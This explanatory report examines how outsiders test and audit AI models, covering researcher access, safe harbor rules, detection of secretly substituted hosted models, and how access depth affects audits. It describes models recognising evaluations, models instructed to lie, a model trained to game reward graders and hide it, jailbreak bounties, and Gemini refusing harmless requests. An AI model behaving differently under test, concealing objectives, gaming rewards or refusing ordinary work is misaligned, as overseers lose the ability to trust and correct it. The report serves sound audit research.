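Anthropic has an External Researcher Access Program for AI safety research. In 2025 it offered free API credits but no models that were not already public, so it reduced the cost of testing but did little to increase its depth. OpenAI runs a network of outside red teamers, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI selects the members, commissions the work and decides who does what, and some members may spend only five to ten hours a year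 on this work. Researchers interested in safety and misuse can also apply to a separate OpenAI programme.

Companies also pay for reports of flaws. In the bug bounty rules it published in May 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. Researchers must also wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone else about a flaw. The scheme excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, although Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them. It has paid for jailbreaks separately. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic asked people to attack safeguards that it had chosen and not yet released, and offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many topics.

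### The proposal for a safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to penalize good-faith researchers for testing released models. They call this a safe harbor, a term security researchers already use for a company's promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly.

The legal part is a promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. They would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, and keep dangerous details confidential for a fixed period, usually 90 days. In a dispute, someone other than the company would judge afterwards whether the researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this outside judgment the most important condition, because a promise gives little protection if the company can interpret it as it likes.

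The technical part protects researchers' accounts. A company could let universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get protected accounts, and hold those bodies responsible for any misuse. Or it could make that decision itself and offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspends, ideally with independent reviewers. Under the first option, the company could still leave out its critics through its choice of partner bodies.

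A company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal charges. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images, even to test a safeguard. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

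The proposal has had some effect. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on their paper, asked governments to make a safe harbor a priority. In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise for its customers to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them.

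This comes close to the legal half of the proposal, but each company decides whether to adopt it. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the rules it published there four months later still excluded jailbreaks and let Anthropic decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. On the technical side, OpenAI's consumer terms let a suspended user appeal, but the appeal goes to OpenAI's own support team.

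### Why developers limit testing

Developers have good reason for these limits, because a tester and a criminal may send the same messages. Someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack may be testing whether it refuses or may want to carry out the attack, and the company sees only the text and the account details. If it let anyone who claimed to be a researcher bypass the safeguards, attackers would make the same claim. Identity checks help, and a government laboratory should pass them more easily than an anonymous researcher.

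Control over accounts is also one of the main safety advantages of a closed model. AISI notes that developers of closed models can watch for misuse, improve their safeguards and withdraw a model, but permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. Because DeepSeek V4's weights are public, CAISI can test the model without permission, but anyone else can also remove its safeguards.

Companies also worry that a competitor could collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is known as distillation. OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid trying to extract the model or using its output to develop competing ones, and Anthropic bans training on Claude's output without permission. Like distillation, a large evaluation involves sending many thousands of questions and storing the answers, so a company may find it hard to tell the two apart.

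These reasons justify checking who a tester is and watching for bulk copying. They are a weaker case for letting the company alone decide which research is legitimate, because it also has a commercial interest in the answer. Stanford HAI argues that few companies help outside researchers because they fear exposing flaws in their products. On the worry about misuse, Longpre and colleagues argue that attackers would gain nothing from their safe harbor, because it would protect only people who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules. This argument works better for lawsuits than for decisions about accounts, because a court can take months to decide whether someone acted in good faith, while a company has to decide within minutes whether to keep answering.

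A public body could avoid much of this difficulty because the company can easily confirm the body's identity. Anthropic's usage policy allows contracts that adapt the rules to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. But unless a law entitles government testers to take samples, they still need Anthropic's agreement to try jailbreaks on Claude.

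## Does the model that was tested behave like the one the public uses?

An inspector who tests one tablet of a medicine learns something about the rest of its batch, because the factory made them all from the same mixture. Someone who tests a hosted model, one that runs on a company's servers, can't assume that other answers come from the same model. The company can change the model overnight or send two customers' questions to different models, and the customers see only text.

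### What can change behind an account

Companies often update hosted models without saying what changed. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, which explains how the company tests chatbots on false news stories, developers regularly adjust their models and guardrails. A user's subscription, location, language and earlier conversations can also affect the answers.

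In late August 2026, users of Google's Gemini app began complaining that it was refusing harmless requests, such as one about converting a document to the Markdown text format. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) links the complaints to an update whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The complaints are weak evidence of what Google changed, but outsiders had little other evidence.

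Hosts also compress models to save money. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, which slightly changes the model's answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, looked at nine companies that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models. Only two disclosed any shortcut that could alter the answers. Together.ai mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which means reusing a stored answer for a similar question.

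One name may cover several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it announced that a router would choose between a fast model and a slower one for harder questions. A dishonest host can secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. It found that the resold models often behaved differently from the official ones, and that some were probably not the models the sellers claimed.

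A company can give the same model different system prompts and safeguards in its chat app and its API. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* describes differences, some of them large, between chatbot and API answers from the same model, and attributes them to extra safeguards on the chatbots.

### Chatbots and the midterm elections

The difference between an app and an API became a public dispute before the American midterm elections of November 2026. A nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) had commissioned a test of seven chatbots, using questions that Google's autocomplete suggests to people searching about the elections. Its founder reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% could have misled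 a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

NPR covered the study in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had checked Claude's API answers against those on the website and found them comparable.

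Both sides had an interest in the answer, and neither statement settles it. IFPG ran its comparison internally, and Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been off. Web search is one feature that could change a model's answers. In April, Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reported that, when asked about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. A model that answers without searching relies on what it learned in training and is more likely to give an outdated deadline.

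Repeating the test would not settle the dispute either, because the product has changed. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve answers to people seeking voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Testers can avoid Anthropic's objection by using the consumer product. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, did this in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which tested the default consumer models of six developers with 15 ordinary questions and five adversarial ones for each state. IFPG's study had collected 151,872 answers by late October. A sample that large is much easier to collect through an API, especially since OpenAI's consumer terms forbid automated extraction of answers. A tester may therefore have to choose between collecting a large sample and testing the version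 that voters use.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model in April 2025. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in his notes on *llama 4*, gave a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The experimental version ranked second, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

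After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and added the released version of the model to the leaderboard.

Meta told TechCrunch that it experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*. Meta described the leaderboard entry as a version optimized for chat that "also performs well on LM Arena", and said it had released its open version and would see what developers did with it. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But nothing on the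 leaderboard indicated that the result did not apply to the model visitors could download.

The released Maverick ranked much lower than the experimental version. AINews reported that it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models. A social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. Longer answers and neater formatting seem to explain only a little of this gap. LMArena can correct for both, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental version fell only from second to fifth with the correction. The correction may miss other things that please voters, such as a friendly tone.

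LMArena let the developer supply the version of Maverick to be tested. Market sampling would have prevented the confusion, because anyone who downloaded Maverick after its release got the public version.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A model's identity is harder to check when it runs on somebody else's servers. Asking two copies the same question and comparing the answers doesn't work, because a model's wording is partly random. Reproducing a known benchmark score, as CAISI did to check its own DeepSeek setup, is useful but coarse, since two different models can get the same score.

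The test in *Model Equality Testing* compares many answers at once. It needs a trusted copy of the model, called the reference, which the tester can run from the published weights. The test has five steps:

1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the reference and ten from the API, with the same settings.
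3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. This count is their similarity, k.
4. Average k over pairs of reference answers (P), pairs of API answers (Q) and mixed pairs, and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy: MMD = mean k(P, P) + mean k(Q, Q) − 2 × mean k(P, Q).
5. Draw both sets of answers from the reference, many times over, to see how large the MMD gets by chance. Flag the API if its value is higher than 95% of these.

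If the API runs the reference model, mixed pairs (one reference answer and one API answer) should be as similar as the other pairs, and the MMD should be close to zero. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two API answers at 14, and a mixed pair at only 10. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6, and the tester checks whether chance could produce a value that large.

In simulations with models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, which halves the number of bits in each weight. It almost always detected a swap to a completely different model, but detected swaps between some Llama models only about three times in four. It could also detect a small amount of extra training, even when that training used computer code and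 the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 hosted copies of four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. To avoid penalizing hosts for half precision, the mildest compression, they flagged a copy only if it differed from both the half-precision and full-precision models. They flagged 11. Perplexity's copies failed every test, and its copy of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together.ai, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and others can check the result using the published code and data.

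A flagged copy is different, but not necessarily worse. On coding problems, copies with a larger MMD tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. The test also doesn't show why a copy differs, so a harmless change of settings and a cheap substitute may look alike.

### When only some of the answers are false

A host that swaps the model for one request in ten is harder to catch than one that swaps it for all of them. A host that watches its traffic may also suspect an audit if it gets the same prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The tester typically generates 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model and ranks the API's answer among them by how likely its words are. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally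 likely to land at any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts.

Both tests can wrongly flag honest hosts, because hosts choose different temperatures (the setting that controls randomness), discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated versions of the two tests to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests and short answers, neither recalibrated test detected a host that replaced 10% of the answers. Mei and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had adapted the older tests themselves, but they also tried sampling closer to Gao's original procedure and again detected nothing.

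Their own method works out how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here, s is the surprise at each token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. H and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprise at that point under the claimed model. The tester first finds the single temperature that brings the z-scores of the whole batch closest to zero, which corrects for most of the effect of a host's ordinary settings. The tester then counts the answers that still have a z above 3. A substitute model produces more such answers than an honest host's settings do.

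Mei and colleagues tested this method on 26 apparently genuine hosted copies of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. For each copy, it gave a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and the API charges were less than 16 cents.

The method often missed the substitute a cheating host would probably try first, the previous release of the same model. In one set-up with short answers, it caught this substitution only 33% of the time. In another, with longer answers, it hardly ever caught it, however many requests the tester sent. The method also raised flags when a host openly added its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A tester who gets a flag should therefore ask the host about its settings before alleging fraud.

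Hosts can also try to defeat the tests. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which providers escaped detection by compressing the model, substituting it at random, or treating benchmark questions differently from other requests. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes tests based only on outputs as often fragile against realistic substitution. Many of the alternatives need access to the model's internals or an honest provider. One approach, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) call *DiFR*, needs the host's cooperation. It uses a shared random seed so that a checker with a trusted copy of the model can retrace the choice of each word instead of comparing averages.

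All of these tests depend on having a trusted copy, which outsiders don't have for a closed model like Claude or GPT-6. They can compare today's answers with answers they collected earlier, a use that Gao and colleagues suggest for their test. This can show that the service has changed, but not whether the first answers came from the model the company named. A government institute that tests a closed model before release is better placed, because it could keep the model's answers and compare them with those an ordinary account gets to the same prompts after launch. New safeguards or a new system prompt would also change the answers, so the institute would still need to ask the developer what had changed.

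### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 300 prompts and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 clean trials, the upper bound is about 1%. If the public sends a million such prompts a day, the clean result is compatible with up to about 10,000 harmful answers a day. The tester would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

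The same arithmetic applies to routing. If a host sends 1% of requests to another model, a tester who makes 300 requests has about a 5% chance of never reaching that model.

The trials have to be independent. Sending ten prompts 30 times each gives 300 answers but covers only ten prompts, and the model may fail every time on a wording that wasn't tried. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. In a separate test, NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, four of them gave lists of candidates to some of the imaginary voters in the test, as Bot Mutiny recounts. A tester who sent only opening questions could have recorded hundreds of refusals and never seen a list.

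OpenAI raised the opposite objection, that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one week of September. These are fair points about how often voters will see such lists, but they don't show that the refusals are reliable.

### Products that recognise a test

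All this assumes that the product behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University used portable analysers to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary American roads, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the standard test on rollers in a California government laboratory.

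Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulators tested the cars again and still found high emissions. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models, the company admitted that it had installed a "defeat device". According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, this software detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. About 482,000 cars in the United States had it.

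The engineers exposed this by measuring emissions in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. Buying a Volkswagen from a dealer and testing it on rollers would not have been enough, because the cars on sale also had the software and would have passed.

A language model may get similar clues from a prompt, such as an oddly tidy scenario or an invented company. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92.

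More recent work confirms that leading models can often recognise tests, but also shows that this ability is hard to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at UK AISI, is a benchmark built from tests in developers' safety reports and a variety of real conversations. The choice of model that had written the real conversations explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and could change which model ranked as most aware. A question that drew out one model's awareness well could do little better than chance with another, so a low score may mean only that the researcher asked the wrong question.

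A model that can recognise a test when asked may still answer as usual during it, and testers have experimented with ways to detect answers that a model has deliberately falsified. The Volkswagen case also differs because the company added its software deliberately, whereas a model may learn during training to tell tests from real use without anyone at the developer wanting it to. Even an honest developer could therefore supply a model that behaves differently when tested.

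Market sampling protects a tester against a specially prepared version, such as the experimental Maverick. It doesn't help against a model that behaves differently when the prompt looks like a test, because the prompt is the same whoever paid for the account. Testers can come closest to real conditions by using prompts that look like real use. This is fairly easy for voting questions, which IFPG could copy from Google's suggestions. It is much harder for hacking, because testers cannot let a model attack a real company's network to find out whether it behaves differently there.

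## What can testers learn from outputs alone, and what requires a view inside the model?

A tester who sees only a model's answers can measure how it behaves on the prompts they try, which is enough for many jobs, such as counting how often a chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline. Answers alone are less reliable for judging whether a model is lying, whether it still has a dangerous ability that training has only covered up, or whether the developer has passed on the model's real answer. Looking inside the model can help with these questions, but experiments give mixed results on how much.

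### What a tester does at each level

Three of the four terms for depth of access come from software testing and security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI and added the fourth, outside-the-box access.

A black-box tester writes prompts and studies the answers. They can run a benchmark, try jailbreaks by hand, or have a program generate and send thousands of prompts. They can also develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model, then try it on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way.

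Grey-box access often means seeing probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit (z), and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, then picks one at random according to these probabilities. A black-box tester sees only the chosen tokens, which makes rare behaviour hard to study. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the tester needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer's interface reports probabilities for text that the tester supplies, a grey-box tester can calculate the answer's probability without repeated tries by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for wordings the tester has thought of, and the model may give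 the same harmful advice in other words.

White-box access lets a tester use gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. The tester can use them to work towards an input that makes the model fail, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish, and a person would be unlikely to try them. A tester with white-box access can also change the model's activations directly and see whether it misbehaves.

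Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent, for example by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a concept in them. The third method is fine-tuning. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often survives, and a small number of new training examples can make it accessible again. By fine-tuning the model, a tester can find out what it would do if someone removed its refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do all of this without permission.

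Outside-the-box access helps testers decide where to look. The developer's own test results show which risks it has already examined, so testers can concentrate on the others. Details of the training may suggest likely faults. For example, if an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers during training, the model may have picked up their biases. Source code and settings save time, because fine-tuning a large model properly can take weeks of trial and error.

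Writers disagree about whether fine-tuning counts as white-box access. Casper and colleagues say it does. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own examples as grey-box access, and as white-box only if the tester can also change the training objective.

### The case against relying on black-box tests

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in January 2024, outside testers of leading closed models were known to have had only black-box access and a little background information. They feared that this practice would become a rule. They note that Google lobbied the European Union in 2021 on its planned AI law, arguing that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code.

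Testers who see only a model's outputs can show that a failure exists by finding a prompt that causes it, but they cannot rule out a failure this way because they cannot try every prompt. Someone who understood the model's internal workings could in principle predict its behaviour for whole classes of prompts at once.

A black-box tester can check whether a model panders to users' politics by comparing its answers to conservative and liberal users. With white-box access, a tester can train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe can do this, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, even on prompts that nobody has tried.

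The example also shows a weakness in the argument. A probe may fail because the information isn't there or because the probe is too simple to find it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect and that nobody has thoroughly analyzed a large model, so in 2024 testers could mostly only hope for the stronger assurance.

The paper's other arguments don't depend on progress in interpretability. A tester who sees only outputs can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that an attacker might get around. When asked to explain a decision, models often give reasons that don't match how they reached it. A weak audit may also do harm if it gives the public false confidence in a product. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access, but these arguments don't rely on the contributors'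 authority.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, see more merit in black-box tests. They call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system. They argue that the method works whatever the model's design, avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and suits AI well because testers can easily query a system repeatedly. They also say that it shows how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if testers have the version the public uses and the model does not behave differently when it detects a test.

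The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. In both, black-box access has some use, and Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more access than that.

### The access levels proposed in 2026

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice says developers who sign it should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. To help define it, Charnock, Casper and colleagues proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

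| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, a safeguards-off version, filters the tester can switch off | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' verdicts | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester sets, the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they work | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests, settings for tools and data connections | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
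| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Even AL1, the lowest level in this scheme, gives testers more than a customer can buy, because it includes unreleased checkpoints and a version with safeguards turned off. Market sampling of a closed model therefore gives testers less access than any level in the scheme.

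Charnock and colleagues believe the code requires at least AL1, although they admit the code is open to interpretation. Developers had not always provided AL1; outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a week or less. The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" for leading companies. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box testing on a closed model, so AL3 was still experimental.

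Brundage and colleagues compiled a much broader list of more than 30 kinds of access. Only seven concern the model directly. One of these would show an auditor the routing rules that decide which model answers a request. Ordinary customers can only guess at those rules. Most of the other kinds of access concern the company, and include records of computing use, board minutes, staff interviews and casual conversations with employees.

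Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, rather than what access the tester receives, as AL1 to AL3 do. At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and takes much of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor has grey-box access for months, repeats some of the company's own tests, and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. AAL-3 involves white-box access to all the company's models over several years, and AAL-4 is meant to withstand a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditor. They estimate very roughly that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 costs $1 million or more. They thought the top two levels were not yet feasible.

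Both schemes rank access by expert judgement, on the assumption that more access leads to better results. Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one kind of access can generally replace another. For instance, they think a tester without white-box access would struggle to find a hidden backdoor, even with the complete training data. Neither paper measured how much a given kind of access improves an audit.

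### How Goyal, Cen and Ho measured the value of access

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), dated 25 November, compares three things an auditor might ask for: deeper access, more queries and more computing power. Cen also co-wrote the 2024 defence of black-box testing.

In each experiment a small neural network, the probe, plays the auditor. It receives whatever the access level allows and tries to answer the audit question. The experiment has four steps:

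1. Build or choose models for which the right answer to the audit question is already known.
2. Train a probe with a certain level of access, number of queries and size, then test it on cases it has not seen.
3. Repeat for every combination of the three. Each combination gets 64 runs, with different random choices.
4. Draw contour lines through the combinations that give equally good audits, like lines of equal height on a map.

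The contour lines show whether one resource can replace another. If an audit with little access and many queries lies on the same line as one with deep access and few queries, an auditor who is refused access can make up for it with more queries. The access levels start with the model's final output, then add its scores or probabilities, then its hidden layers, one at a time, from the layer nearest the output back towards the input. (A hidden layer is one of the stages of calculation between input and output.)

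#### Estimating unfairness

The first audit question was how differently a model treats two groups of people. The models were 1,650 small classifiers, each of which took five numbers as input and gave a yes-or-no prediction. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for the two groups:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

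More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. If predictions within each group have a standard deviation of σ, and the auditor splits n queries equally between the groups, a simple estimate of the gap has a standard error of 2σ/√n. Going from 4 queries to 100, the smallest and largest numbers in the experiment, cuts that error by four fifths. For audits of this kind, a tester with an ordinary account and a large budget is at little disadvantage.

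#### Detecting falsified answers

In the second experiment, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For example, if a bank's lending model rejects an applicant, the developer could return the response for a similar applicant whom the model would accept. The substitute was the most similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The experiment used another 1,500 small classifiers.

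Goyal and colleagues scored this audit, and the next one, with a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The probe gives each response a suspicion score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen falsified response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one:

AUROC = P(score of falsified response > score of honest response)

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks responses, not what share of its alarms are right. A detector that catches 90% of falsified responses and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones has an AUROC of roughly 0.96. If one response in 100 is falsified, that detector will flag nine falsified responses and 99 honest ones out of 1,000.

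With only the final predictions, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A yes or no answer doesn't show which input produced it. Adding the model's raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only for probes that had access to more than the predictions.

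This is the clearest case in the paper for deeper access, but testers who receive activations through a developer's interface still have to trust that they are real. A determined developer could fake activations as well as answers, although Goyal and colleagues point out that faking many consistent layers is harder than flipping one answer. Testers who download the weights don't need to detect substituted answers, because they run the model themselves.

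#### Detecting lies

The third experiment used real open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether simple statements were true or false, sometimes with instructions to be truthful and sometimes with instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

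| AUROC | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one trained on 3,000 transcripts without it. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With the most data, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035.

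Full access added much more for Mistral's model than for Google's Gemma, because probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Gemma. With Mistral's model, access to deeper layers also kept helping, and extra transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. So an access rule based on tests of one model may be wrong for another.

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on three other kinds of lie. In the first, a model told a user who had said they meant harm that it didn't know the answer to their question. In the second, it gave such a user a different answer from its usual one. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its usual description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the second kind, it was about 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral,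 no better than guessing.

More training data made this slightly worse on average, and so did deeper access for some kinds of lie. This is probably because the probes had partly learned to recognise a model following an instruction to deceive, and more exposure to that situation fitted them more closely to it. This is a serious problem for real audits, because a tester looking for deception in a new model doesn't know in advance what form it will take.

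#### How far these results reach

Two of the three experiments used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used one audit question and benchmark data. Goyal and colleagues say their curves do not represent all audits. The paper's contour charts also show the best of 64 runs, chosen by results on the test set, so they somewhat overstate performance. But the results are a lower bound on what an auditor could do with the same resources, because a better method might achieve more.

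The text-only probe for lie detection worked from compressed counts of the words in the question and the reply. A person or a good language model could read the actual text, and could spot many of these lies by checking whether the statement was true. The probe also couldn't ask follow-up questions, as a real black-box tester would. The small advantage from using one hidden layer, 0.92 against 0.90, is therefore weak evidence that inside access beats a skilled questioner. It is better evidence that a little inside access helps when the tester has few examples and can't check the facts.

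The paper suggests that auditors and companies could bargain over access. A company that will not show its model's internals could offer more queries and computing power instead. This would be a reasonable trade if the auditor is testing for fairness, but a poor one if the auditor is trying to detect falsified answers.

### The search for a hidden objective

Researchers can also compare levels of access by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere ran such an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

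Three of the four teams in the game found the model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues present the game as a comparison of access levels, in which a team with the weights and training data succeeded and the team limited to an API did not. But only one team was limited to an API, so skill or luck could explain its failure. Access to the weights also came with access to the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

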